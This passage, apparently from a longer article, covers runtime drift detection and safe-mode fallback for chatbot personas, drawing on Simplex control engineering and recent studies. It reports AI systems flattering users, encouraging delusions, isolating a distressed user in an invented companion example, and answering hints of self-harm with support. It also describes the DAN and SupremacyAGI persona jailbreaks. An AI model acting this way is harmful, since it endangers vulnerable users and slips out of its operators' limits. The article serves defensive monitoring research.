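# Drift detection and safe-mode reversion as runtime safeguards for chatbot personas

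## Chatbot personas, drift and the idea of a safe mode

A chatbot's persona is the character it presents to its users, including its name, manner, values and limits. The underlying large language model can write as many different characters, and the one it presents can change over a long conversation. A chatbot drifts when its behaviour departs from a stated baseline during a conversation. One proposed safeguard scores the conversation for drift as it runs and, when the score triggers an alarm, returns the system to a default or restricted state called safe mode. The idea comes from control engineering, where designers of aircraft and factory systems have used such fallbacks for decades.

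Microsoft encountered this problem publicly in February 2023, during a limited preview of its Bing chatbot. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked with the chatbot for two hours. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, its replies grew increasingly bizarre, and it wrote that it wanted to hack other computers and encouraged Roose to leave his wife. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first seven days of testing, Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone its designers had not intended. It said this happened because very long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and because the model sometimes mirrors users' tone. Microsoft expected that most users would never encounter this, and it considered adding a tool to clear the conversation and start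 again. Soon afterwards, it capped conversations at six turns.

### How a persona arises

Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. The resulting base model has no default personality. It continues whatever text it is given and is good at matching the voice. Understanding AI gave 143 words of a recent article by one of its own writers to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the model correctly identified the writer, although the article was newer than the model. The tendency to continue text also makes a base model awkward to use. Asked for the capital of France, it may respond with more questions about capitals, because lists of such questions are common on the internet. Researchers got around this by formatting the input as a script in which a user asks and an assistant answers, so that the model fills in the assistant's line.

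A script leaves the assistant's character open, so developers define it with further training. For its InstructGPT model of early 2022, OpenAI first trained on chat sessions written by people, then hired 40 contractors to rank the model's responses, and used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to push the model towards the responses that ranked well. This kind of training produces the default Assistant, the helpful, harmless character that a model shows when nobody has assigned it another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the process to choosing one character from an enormous cast and placing it centre stage. The model can still play the other characters. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the models they studied were only loosely tethered to the Assistant.

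An operator, the business that offers the chatbot to the public, can then assign its own persona. It does this mostly through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's messages. The same model can serve as a companion, a tutor or a shop assistant, depending on its system prompt.

The system prompt comes at the start of the context, which is all the text the model reads before its next reply, including every earlier turn of the conversation. This matters for drift because the system prompt's share of the context shrinks as the conversation grows. If a system prompt is 300 words long and each turn adds 150, the operator's instructions make up about 2% of what the model reads after 100 turns. Length alone need not cause drift, but the earlier turns are also examples of how the character talks, and the model has learned above all to continue text in the same manner.

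While the model reads and writes, it computes many internal numbers, called activations. Researchers with access to the activations can look for drift there as well as in the text. Anthropic's team looked for it along a direction in the activations that they named the Assistant Axis.

### Guarding a model while it runs

Training changes the model before release and so affects every conversation, whereas a runtime safeguard acts on a single conversation as it happens. Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* for using runtime safeguards as well as training. Mathematically proving good behaviour before release is impractical for language models, because their reasoning is opaque, their output varies from run to run and their developers keep updating them. A monitor can still check the model's behaviour against a specification and intervene. *Watchdogs and Oracles* is a vision paper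 with no experiments, but its argument doesn't depend on any. A monitor is limited to what it can observe, which is the text and, for whoever hosts the model, some internal signals.

For chatbot personas, the safeguard is a loop of five steps.

1. Baseline: the builder fixes what counts as normal behaviour, whether that of the default Assistant or that of an assigned persona.
2. Detector: a component scores the conversation for departure from that baseline.
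3. Decision: a rule turns the scores into an alarm, or into no alarm.
4. Reversion: the system moves into safe mode, for example through new instructions, a change to the activations, a different model or an end to the chat.
5. Return to normal service: another rule settles when the persona comes back, if it does.

The detector has to keep running after a reversion because the conversation can drift again. The steps also depend on one another. For example, if the builder has chosen the wrong baseline, even a very accurate detector will flag a companion persona for being warm.

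### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers worked out a version of this loop in the 1990s. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described the Simplex architecture as a way to install new control software in a running plant, even if the new software contains errors. In its usual form, Simplex has a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simpler controller that engineers trust, and a switch that transfers control between them. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller written for that aircraft and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Sha writes that the normal controller should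 keep the aircraft within the limits that the secondary one could handle.

Most of the difficulty lies in the timing of the switch. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, call a state of the system admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. A recoverable state has to meet a stricter test: if the trusted controller takes over there, it can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, write this down compactly. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows when the system takes action *a* in state *s*, and let *β*(*s*) be the action the trusted controller would choose. The recoverable region *R* is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and for which

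*s* ∈ *R* implies *f*(*s*, *β*(*s*)) ∈ *R*.

The switch must fire whenever the capable controller proposes an action that would take the system out of *R*.

Their example is a ground rover whose trusted controller only brakes, as hard as it can. At speed *v*, with maximum deceleration *a*, the rover needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 4 metres per second, with a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that distance is 4 metres. A rover 3 metres from a wall at that speed has hit nothing, so its state is admissible, but it will crash whatever the switch does. The switch also needs a margin for the time between checks. If it checks twice a second, the rover can travel another 2 metres before the next check, so the switch must apply the brakes once the wall is within 6 metres.

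Phan and colleagues note that in the traditional design, the trusted controller then keeps control permanently. Newer designs, such as the one in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), hand control back once the system is safe and stable.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, extend Simplex to drones and vehicles that use large general-purpose AI models. They describe the design as separating capability from authority. The AI model may propose any action, but it keeps its authority to act only while the monitor can justify that. They also distinguish switching from shielding, in which the guard rejects or modifies a single action and leaves the capable controller in charge. In a chatbot, withholding one bad reply with a filter is shielding, while reverting to safe mode is switching.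 However, the paper is a research agenda for physical machines, and applying it to conversation is a large step.

### Three conditions for a chatbot

Foo's slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, on Sha's 2001 paper of the same title, list the conditions a Simplex switch must meet. The system must take control from the faulty controller before the state becomes inadmissible, and the trusted controller must be able to control the system from that point. The state must then stay admissible and settle at its target. For a chatbot, this means the fallback must be safe, the alarm must come in time, and the switch must take effect.

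An engineer can prove that a braking rover stops, but nobody has a comparable proof that the default Assistant is safe. The Assistant comes out of the same opaque training as every other character the model can play, so the case for its safety has to rest on experiment. Anthropic's researchers had three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) take on various personas in the first turn of a conversation, then sent them harmful requests. The models rarely complied when their activations lay near the Assistant end of the axis, but sometimes did when their activations lay far from it. This is decent evidence that the default Assistant was the safer character on those models, though it falls well short of verification. A cruder fallback, such as a fixed message with the number of a crisis line, is much easier to check and closer to the spirit of Simplex. However, while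 a rover is safe once it has stopped, a distressed person may be worse off if their companion abruptly turns into a fixed message.

Timing is harder too, because no equation gives the next state of a conversation. Foo mentions that engineers in chemical-process control typically lack a precise model of the plant and may have to find the recovery region by experiment. Chatbot builders can at best do the same. Zheng and colleagues note that a threshold estimated from tests is empirical and carries no formal guarantee. A single reply can also do harm, so an alarm that fires after the reply has reached the user may be too late to prevent it.

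The analogy is weakest on whether switching to safe mode takes effect. Sha wants engineers to verify, among other properties, that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one. A chatbot whose safe mode is the same model reading the same conversation lacks this protection, because the model reads the drifted turns before it writes its first reply in safe mode. Both of Microsoft's explanations for Bing's behaviour, confusion in long sessions and the mirroring of tone, would apply just as well to that reply. Microsoft's proposed tool would have avoided this problem by clearing the context, but that also discards everything the user has said.

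### Three routes to bad behaviour

Chatbots can drift from their personas without anyone intending it. Anthropic's researchers simulated thousands of conversations with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models stayed close to the default Assistant in coding conversations but moved steadily away from it in therapy-style conversations and philosophical discussions about the nature of AI. Emotional disclosure by the user, pressure on the model to reflect on itself and requests for a particular authorial voice all predicted this drift. Because the users were simulated, the results help identify risky topics but provide little evidence of how often real conversations drift. Real conversations do sometimes drift, and Understanding AI cites the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian corporate recruiter who had used ChatGPT for years for things like recipes. In May 2025 he asked it about the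 number pi, and the conversation turned to philosophy. When he questioned how scientists model the world, the model, GPT-4o, called his doubt "incredibly insightful", and the conversation continued for weeks.

In slow escalation, a user steers the conversation in small steps towards behaviour that the model would have refused if asked outright. Each message seems mild compared with the one before, so a detector that compares each turn only with the previous turn will register very little change. It needs a fixed baseline. The user need not be malicious. One of Anthropic's simulated users pressed Qwen 3 32B to agree that it was awakening to consciousness, and over the conversation the model went from sensible hedging to actively encouraging the delusion. Microsoft's phrase for what happened to Bing, "prompted/provoked", could cover either slow escalation or drift that nobody intended, and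 it is often impossible to tell from a transcript which occurred.

A single jailbreak, an input meant to make the model give output it is trained to refuse, works at once. The best-known early example, from December 2022, told ChatGPT to pretend to be DAN, short for "do anything now", a character free of the usual rules. OpenAI patched it, users rewrote it, and DAN went through at least 13 versions over the following year. In February 2024 a Reddit user found that one leading question could make Microsoft's Copilot call itself SupremacyAGI and demand worship; Microsoft fixed that within days. A drift detector has no trend to pick up in these cases, because the persona changes between one reply and the next. Training has done much to prevent such jailbreaks. Understanding AI judges that developers have mostly stopped casual users who try persona jailbreaks, but that experts still regularly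 succeed.

### An invented example: Mara

Mara is a companion persona invented as an example. The operator's system prompt describes Mara as warm, a little teasing and curious about the user's day. It also forbids Mara from claiming to be human or posing as a romantic partner, and requires Mara to take any mention of self-harm seriously and point the user to human help.

One evening a user in distress talks with Mara for 100 turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. The early turns go as the operator intended. Around turn 40 the chatbot starts to agree that the user's friends do not understand, and by turn 70 it presents itself as the only one who does. At turn 85 the user hints at thoughts of self-harm. The outline resembles a conversation that Anthropic simulated with Llama 3.3 70B, in which the model gradually took on the role of a romantic companion and responded with enthusiastic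 support when the simulated user alluded to self-harm.

Mara has drifted from the default Assistant by the end of the first turn, because the operator asked for something warmer and more teasing. She doesn't drift from the persona in the system prompt until about turn 40. An alarm at turn 85 could still come before the worst reply, but by then the context holds about 45 turns in which Mara has sided with the user against everyone else. The user has also spent the evening confiding in Mara and will notice a change in the next message.

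## Setting a baseline and measuring drift

Drift is measured as a distance from a chosen baseline. Measured from one baseline, Mara drifted at turn 1; measured from another, she stayed in character until about turn 40. Both readings are right. Researchers have chosen different baselines, so a change that counts as drift in one study would count as recovery in another.

### Four baselines

Mara scores differently against each of four possible baselines. An operator usually cares most about the assigned persona, as the system prompt describes it. Safety researchers often start from the default Assistant instead, as *The Assistant Axis* (Anthropic, 2026) does. A builder can also measure drift from a set of limits on harmful content, which apply whatever character the chatbot presents, or from manner of speech alone (how warm, formal or sarcastic the replies are).

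| Baseline | Mara at turn 1 | Mara at turn 70 | After a fallback to the default Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned persona | No drift | Drifted | Drifted: Mara has gone |
| Default Assistant | Drifted: warmer, more teasing | Drifted further | No drift |
| Limits on harmful content | No drift | Perhaps none yet | No drift, if the Assistant keeps to the limits |
| Manner of speech the operator asked for | No drift | Little or none | Drifted |

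Turn 70 is hard for a detector to catch. Mara tells a distressed user that only she understands, but in the warm, teasing voice the operator asked for, so a detector that scores manner finds nothing wrong. A filter for harmful content may also miss it, since no single sentence breaks a rule. A detector that uses the default Assistant as its baseline does register the change, but it has been flagging Mara since the first turn. A human reader can see that Mara is no longer the companion the operator described, but an automatic detector can't unless someone has specified that a kind companion doesn't turn people against their friends.

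The last column shows a conflict that no measuring method can remove. A companion that falls back to the default Assistant has drifted completely from its assigned persona and returned exactly to its trained default. People may disagree about whether that counts as a repair. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites interview and survey studies in which people report distress when a companion system's behaviour changes. Its own dataset of ten people's relationships with an AI companion gives an idea of how involved such users can become, with the longest relationship running to 12,627 messages over 115 days.

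### Personas that fade into the default

Chatbots often drift between an assigned persona and the default Assistant, which makes the conflict matter more than it would if they drifted in random directions. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2026) ran seven models through dialogues of more than 100 rounds and found that fidelity to the persona fell over the dialogue, especially when the model also had a task to complete. The replies increasingly resembled those of the same model with no persona.

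Manner of speech moves the same way. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed sarcastic and cold personas on three models over 100 turns. The sarcastic ones became less adversarial, particularly on the DeepSeek and GPT models, and the cold ones became warmer and more human-like on all three. The study compared the personas with the same model's default as it changed over the same number of turns, and found that they were converging on that moving target. It makes sense for builders to do the same, because a model with no persona also talks differently at turn 100 than at turn 1. Comparing turn 100 of the persona with turn 1 of the default mixes the two changes together.

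A safe mode that restores the default Assistant doesn't fix fading, where the persona drifts back towards that default. A detector with the assigned persona as its baseline would raise the alarm, but the safe mode would only restore the Assistant that the companion had already become. Mara's drift is different, since by turn 70 she is moving away from both her persona and the default. A builder should therefore record the direction of the drift as well as its size. Drift towards the default is mostly a fault in the product, and a fresh copy of the system prompt may be the better response. Safe mode is meant for drift away from both the persona and the default.

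### The agent called Paul

Sometimes a persona falls back to the default without anyone seeing it happen. Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated one such case in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* The agent, an always-on personal agent named Paul, ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats (automated messages that prompt an agent to check for anything that needs doing), it received an ordinary greeting from its user on the chat service Discord. It replied by referring to Paul as somebody else and denied that it could reach the user on Discord directly.

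The persona disappeared because the software around the model supplied it when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. In a test session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 between the first and second turns, while the whole conversation history stayed in place. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repeated heartbeats pushed the persona out, but 46 test runs with the persona in the system prompt on every turn produced no failures, including one that replayed the incident word for word.

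When Fraile Navarro reproduced this fault, at least one sign of failure appeared in 37 of 40 sessions, compared with none of the 20 sessions in which the persona was present throughout. A single heartbeat could trigger the failure. Losing the instructions did not always cause confusion of identity, however. Fraile Navarro found none in 20 sessions where the preceding exchange was a persona-rich conversation with a human, so the history could maintain the Paul character for at least a turn. Fraile Navarro also restored the persona in 10 of the failed sessions, and all 10 recovered.

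The agents that seemed to recover are the more troubling result. In the original incident, the user contradicted the agent and it went back to chatting normally. Fraile Navarro later tested 18 agents that had recovered this way by asking each one who was talking. Only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents in the control group. (Those counts use a coding scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after the coders disagreed. Under the original scheme, the counts were 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.) Most of the other recovered agents said they were Claude. Fraile Navarro calls this latent identity reversion, in which the persona information is still in the context but the model no longer speaks as that persona.

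The experiments used one model and scripted messages, so the rates may not carry over to other systems. The finding still matters for choosing a baseline, because Paul's replies had not drifted at all from the default Assistant baseline and a filter for harmful content would have flagged nothing. Developers of detectors for assigned personas should also log the system prompt that actually reaches the model, because the log will show that half of the instructions are missing faster than scoring replies will.

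### Asking the same question twice

The simplest way to measure drift is to ask the chatbot a question at the start, ask it again later and compare the answers. Li and colleagues used an early version of this method in 2024 on self-chats, in which instances of one model talk to each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds.

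Li and colleagues attributed drift to attention decay, which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes as a hypothesis. When a model writes its next word, its attention mechanism gives each earlier piece of text a weight, and the weights add up to one. As the system prompt becomes a smaller part of the context, it therefore tends to get less of the attention. This fits the way assigned personas, which are set in the system prompt, tend to fade into the default. It doesn't explain drift away from the default Assistant, because that character comes from training and doesn't depend on an instruction in the context.

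*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) uses the question-twice method to compute a numerical drift score. It simulates counselling-style conversations between a client and a responder, both played by language models, and the score measures drift in the client's persona.

1. Before the conversation starts, put a set of probe questions to the model and keep the answers. Luo and Laban's probes asked about the client's concerns, emotions and motivations.
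2. After turn *t*, ask the same questions again.
3. Turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. Calculate drift = 1 − cos(*u*, *v*), where *u* is the embedding of the first answer and *v* that of the later one.

The cosine is the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose Mara's answer to "What do you hope for when we talk?" has the embedding (3, 4) before the chat begins. At turn 20 she gives a slightly different answer, with the embedding (4, 3). The dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, both lists have length 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, so drift is 0.04. At turn 70 she answers that she hopes to be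 the only one the user needs, and the embedding is (5, 0). The dot product is 15, the cosine is 0.6 and drift is 0.4.

The method is cheap to run and needs no human judge, but the score measures only how much an answer changes, not whether it improves. An answer that becomes kinder can score as high as one that becomes possessive. The score also counts appropriate changes as drift, such as when a simulated client who began a counselling session anxious answers a question about emotions differently after the session goes well. It is most useful for comparing two versions of a system on the same conversations. Luo and Laban used it to test a new method of storing the dialogue, in which each model sees the earlier turns labelled as its own or its partner's. This lowered drift on all three models they tried, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, in conversations of up to 20 messages.

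### Forking the conversation

Putting probe questions into a live chat changes the chat, because the model reads its own answers on every later turn. A user in distress would also find the interruption strange. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by asking the question on a copy of the chat. They also subtract the drift caused by the chat's length alone.

Ding and colleagues use long programming sessions, which seem remote from companion chatbots but have the advantage of coming from real people. The corpus holds 57 sessions of 28 to 2,484 user turns, donated by 29 people who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The baseline is the default Assistant in its usual programming role. They call the procedure snapshot-then-probe.

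1. Copy the context at a chosen point in the session.
2. On the copy, ask the model to set its task aside, and put one short, unrelated question to it, such as which programming language is its favourite.
3. Have a second model, the judge, score the answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the manner of the default Assistant). The judge sees only the question and the answer.
4. Discard the copy. The original session carries on as if nothing had happened.
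5. Put the same question to the same model after a filler context, a stretch of meaningless placeholder text with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns.
6. Subtract the score after the real session from the score after the filler. Ding and colleagues call the average over all the questions the drift gap.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers five questions about itself as a programmer. After filler, the answers score 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2, an average of 2.8. After a real session, they score 0, 3, 3, 2 and 2, an average of 2.0, so the drift gap is 0.8. The score of 0 corresponds to a real result in the study, where the model disclaimed any preference between programming languages after filler but chose Python after hours of coding.

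Subtracting the filler score is the best idea in the method because it accounts for the effect of context length. If a long context alone made any model's responses worse, the filler would lower the score too, and the gap would stay near zero. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), which measures how stored facts about a user alter a model's reasoning, calls for a further check. Besides an input that should cause no drift, the tester needs one that is sure to cause a lot. Otherwise, a score near zero could mean either that the model is stable or that the test can't detect drift. For Mara, this second input could be a transcript in which she plainly isolates the user.

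To compare models, Ding and colleagues copied one Claude Code session of 1,242 turns at 12 places and gave the copies to 23 models from ten organisations. Seventeen models lost an average of at least 0.30 points per question relative to filler, or at least 1.5 points across the five questions. Among the Anthropic models, the loss ranged from about zero for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so neither the maker nor the model family predicts it well. However, all 23 models read the same transcript, which a Claude model had written. For most of them, the result therefore measures how far they adopt the manner of another model's conversation. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test each model on its own sessions.

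The experiment on all 57 sessions is separate and covers fewer models, and its figures are much less firm. The main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5. When Ding and colleagues scored the answers with judges from five model families, the judges disagreed on whether the average gap was positive or negative, and their pooled estimate was about 1% of the scale. An audit of the judges on the 23-model data gave a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone made two judges agree on 40% of answers, a kappa of 0.42 would mean they agreed on about 65%. The rank correlation between their scores was higher, at 0.75, so the judges roughly agreed on which answers had drifted further but not on how far each had drifted. An alarm threshold of, say, 0.30 would therefore correspond to different amounts of drift under different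 judges.

Measures that don't rely on a judge also suggest that the change is real. Ding and colleagues counted simple features of each answer, such as hedging phrases, expressions of liking and length. These counts separated answers after real sessions from those after filler much as the judge's scores did. The researchers also asked models for a single command with no introduction. After the real session, the Anthropic models broke this rule more often than after filler, and several models from other makers wrote replies many times longer.

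The models still described themselves correctly as AI assistants when asked, but their tone and their readiness to state preferences changed. Such drift isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that names Python as its favourite language has drifted from the default Assistant without coming near a limit on harmful content. The study is good evidence that models depart from their default manner in real use, but it is very weak evidence about companions that turn harmful.

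### Questionnaires and behaviour

ANCHOR, a benchmark by Venkit and colleagues (2026), comes closer to Mara's situation. Behnam and colleagues describe it as a test of whether a companion stays itself, using 2,008 conversations with 27 personas and three ways of handling memory. They class the conversations as generated, so no real users took part. Trajectory accuracy was 44.4%, and the companions' recall of the user's state was close to chance with all three ways of handling memory. The poor recall matters for safety because a companion that can't keep track of how the user is doing will struggle to follow an instruction to take distress seriously, however well it stays in character.

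A tester can check whether a companion's personality has changed by giving it a questionnaire or by watching what it does, but the two methods can disagree. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) gave 100 personas a 44-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits before and after 11 life events, on eight models, and also scored the decisions the personas made in set scenarios. The changes in questionnaire results were fairly consistent, going in the same direction in at least 80% of cases when the researchers reworded the events. But they barely correlated with the changes in decisions, with correlations between 0.003 and 0.105.

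*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It had models play 75 characters whose traits an online community had already rated. The characters' self-reports correlated with the community's ratings at an average of 0.62. Profiles drawn from their behaviour correlated slightly less, at 0.57 for set scenarios and 0.52 for open-ended talk.

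These results can be reconciled because they come from different comparisons. The 0.62 comes from comparing different characters, and a questionnaire may well tell a bold character from a timid one. The tiny correlations come from comparing a character with its earlier self. A bathroom scale that is accurate to five kilos can distinguish a child from an adult but is useless for tracking a diet. Drift is a change within one character, so the tiny correlations are the relevant result, and a builder shouldn't rely on a questionnaire alone to show that Mara hasn't drifted.

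Watching behaviour alone can miss drift. Several agents, including one called Paul, chatted normally and revealed the change only when asked directly. Ding and colleagues found the reverse, with questions about identity answered correctly even though the manner had changed. It is therefore sensible to score the ordinary replies and also ask a few direct questions in a forked copy of the conversation, where the user never sees them.

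### Whether drift is gradual or sudden

A detector can give more warning when drift sets in slowly. Published drift curves are a poor guide to how quickly a single companion drifts, because they are nearly always averages. If ten companions each changed completely in a single turn, the first at turn 10, the next at turn 20 and so on up to turn 100, their average score would still decline steadily over the whole conversation.

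In the programming sessions, Ding and colleagues found the shift already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints, and it declined mildly after that. When they looked more closely at the opening of one session, they found that some models had shifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Shuffled pieces of real sessions and sessions unrelated to the task produced a similar shift, so the models seem to react more to the kind of text they are given than to a slow build-up of events.

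A voice assistant for older adults' care showed nearly the opposite pattern. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) labelled 455 of 4,338 assistant turns (about 10%) as drift, spread over 160 of the 449 sessions. In five of the six session types, drift was rare at the start and most frequent in the later middle. It peaked at 30% in a check-in on memory and thinking, between 70% and 80% of the way through, but never rose above 6% in sessions about the person's past. The study's baseline was what the assistant should have been doing in that session, and an assistant has more chances to stray from a procedure once it is well under way. The timing of drift therefore depends partly on what the tester measures.

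To find where conversations end up, Ko and Geiping had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with no human involved, and computed an embedding for every reply. When two copies of the same model debated, different models' conversations started in a shared region of the embedding space and gradually moved apart, until each model settled into its own region whatever the topic. They call these regions attractor-like, after the states into which a physical system settles. To check that the regions were distinct, they divided the average squared distance from each model's end points to those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own end points. The ratio was above 1 for every model, ranging from 1.50 to 4.08.

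When different models debated, each also pulled the other towards its own region, though unevenly. Claude Haiku moved its partners a lot, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily moved. Ko and Geiping also cite the best-known attractor, which Anthropic reported in 2025. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 were left to talk, they went from philosophy to mutual gratitude to near-wordless symbols in more than 90% of conversations. Human users interrupt and change the subject, so conversations in a companion app are unlikely to reach such clean end states. But if each model usually drifts towards a particular region, a builder can find that region in advance with simulated conversations and check the detector against it.

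The strongest claim for sudden change comes from two physicists at George Washington University. An early version, *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), put the cause down to attention that spreads so thin it snaps. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, replaced this with a contest between two kinds of output. Their baseline is a limit on content: the user of the formula decides what counts as good and bad, and averages the embeddings of six sample phrases for each. Call the good average *B*, the bad average *D* and the pieces of the conversation so far *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on. The model then gives *n*\* good outputs before it tips, where

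*n*\* = Σ (*P*ᵢ·*B* − *P*ᵢ·*D*) exp(*P*ᵢ·*B*/*T*) ÷ [(*B*·*D* − *B*·*B*) exp(*B*·*B*/*T*)],

rounded up to a whole number, with 0 as the minimum. The dot stands for the dot product and *T* is a constant that depends on the model's design. The top line adds up how strongly the conversation favours good output over bad. The bottom line is positive when *B*·*D* is larger than *B*·*B*, and in that case each good output pulls the next one a little closer to the bad region. The good outputs use up the conversation's initial advantage until the model tips. If *B*·*D* is smaller than *B*·*B*, the model can stay on good output indefinitely.

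Johnson and Huo illustrate this with *B* = (0.8, 0), *D* = (0.9, 0.5) and a neutral remark *A* = (0.4, −0.3). Here *B*·*B* is 0.64 and *B*·*D* is 0.72, so the model will eventually tip. The conversation so far is *A*, *C*, *C*, *A*, where *C* is added content, and *T* is 1. If *C* is (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards the bad region, the formula gives 0.14, and the model tips after one good output. If *C* is (−0.2, −0.2), it gives 3.3, and the model tips after four. The good outputs contain no sign of the coming change, so a detector that reads only the text would classify the conversation as normal until the model tipped.

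The evidence for the formula is weaker than the press coverage suggests. Johnson and Huo tested it on 18 combinations of model and prompt, using six models of 124 million to 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The formula correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 16 of the 18 combinations, or 15 of 16 when two borderline cases are excluded. But tipping was immediate in 13 of the 18, so always predicting "immediate" would have been right only three fewer times. Both of the formula's errors involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", where the words resemble the bad phrases but the meaning is good.

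The version published in *Patterns* in October 2026 covers seven models, and the formula was right in 19 of 21 cases, according to Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue*. In Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, outside expert Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield compared the approach to explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug. He also objected that the model leaves out safety training, according to UA.News' *Physicists propose formula for detecting undesirable AI responses*. Johnson replied that advanced systems work on the same mechanical principles and that the tests had included models with billions of parameters. A July follow-up, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), does compare the theory with models of up to 12 billion parameters.

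Xing's point about training is the serious one for chatbot personas, because GPT-2, the main test model, predates the training that produces a default Assistant and so has no such character to lose. Johnson and Huo accept that safety training can move the good and bad regions far enough apart to prevent tipping on a given topic, but they argue that a new topic or a hostile prompt can make tipping possible again. Nobody has yet used the formula to predict when a model will lose an assigned persona like Mara.

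## Detecting drift from the text of a conversation

Many operators rent their model from another company and see only its input and output text. Their detector can read the user's messages, the chatbot's replies or both. Drift is a change in the replies relative to whichever baseline the operator has chosen, so the user's messages may show that someone is pushing the chatbot to change, but not whether it has changed. Some detectors still read only the user's messages, which lets them raise an alarm before the model replies.

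A text detector may use a second language model as a judge, compare the text with reference sentences, or use a classifier trained on whole conversations.

### A second model as judge

A judge needs no training data. The operator describes what to look for, chooses how much of the conversation to supply and asks for a score. The baseline is easy to set because the operator can paste Mara's system prompt into the judge's instructions and ask whether her recent replies still follow it. A judge given only one question and one answer, like the one Ding and colleagues used, takes little compute but would miss a reply that is harmful only because of something the user said earlier.

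*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) describes SHIELD, a supervisor for companion chatbots and the judge closest to Mara's case. SHIELD is a language model with a system prompt that lists five patterns to look for: emotional over-attachment, violations of consent and boundaries, unethical roleplay, manipulative engagement, and reinforcement of social isolation. Mara does the last of these from about turn 40. Such a supervisor needs both sides of the conversation, since over-attachment shows mostly in what the user writes and manipulation in what the companion writes. Although it was written specifically for companions, SHIELD caught only 59% of the problem cases, and it wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. Its developers call it a proof of concept and say its performance can be adjusted by changing the prompt.

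Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on deliberate attacks. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, they compared their own classifier with several general-purpose models on 14,038 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 59.1% of the jailbreak conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 66.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3%. The share of safe conversations wrongly flagged also rose, from 3.8% to 4.3% and then 5.8%. Newer models may do better still at catching jailbreaks. Llama 3.3 70B caught 36.2% when it read the last four turns. The researchers then had it check the full conversation three times, once each for the user's intent, the possible harm and known jailbreak tactics. Counting any positive answer as an alarm raised the share caught to 47.1%, with 5.8% false alarms.

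A judge that rereads the whole conversation after every turn has to process far more text than the conversation contains. If each turn adds 150 words, a 100-turn conversation is 15,000 words long, but the judge reads about 757,500. Judging only every tenth turn reduces the reading but delays the alarm. Judges can also fail by answering a prompt instead of classifying it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that two guard models did this with harmful prompts in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses.

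### Comparison with reference sentences

Comparing embeddings usually takes less compute than running a judge model. The reference can be the chatbot's own earlier answers, as in the drift score of Luo and Laban. Before each turn, they send the model their probe questions in a separate call with the same system prompt and history, so the questions never enter the conversation. Their method uses the model's answers, but it needs that extra call each turn.

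The operator can instead write sample sentences of wanted and unwanted behaviour. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a detector of this kind for coding agents, which are models that write and run software. Its baseline is a set of working habits, such as checking that a program works before reporting success. Compass reads only the user's prompts and scores each one as follows.

1. Compute an embedding of the prompt and its cosine with every reference sentence. The final version has 25 wanted sentences and 35 unwanted ones.
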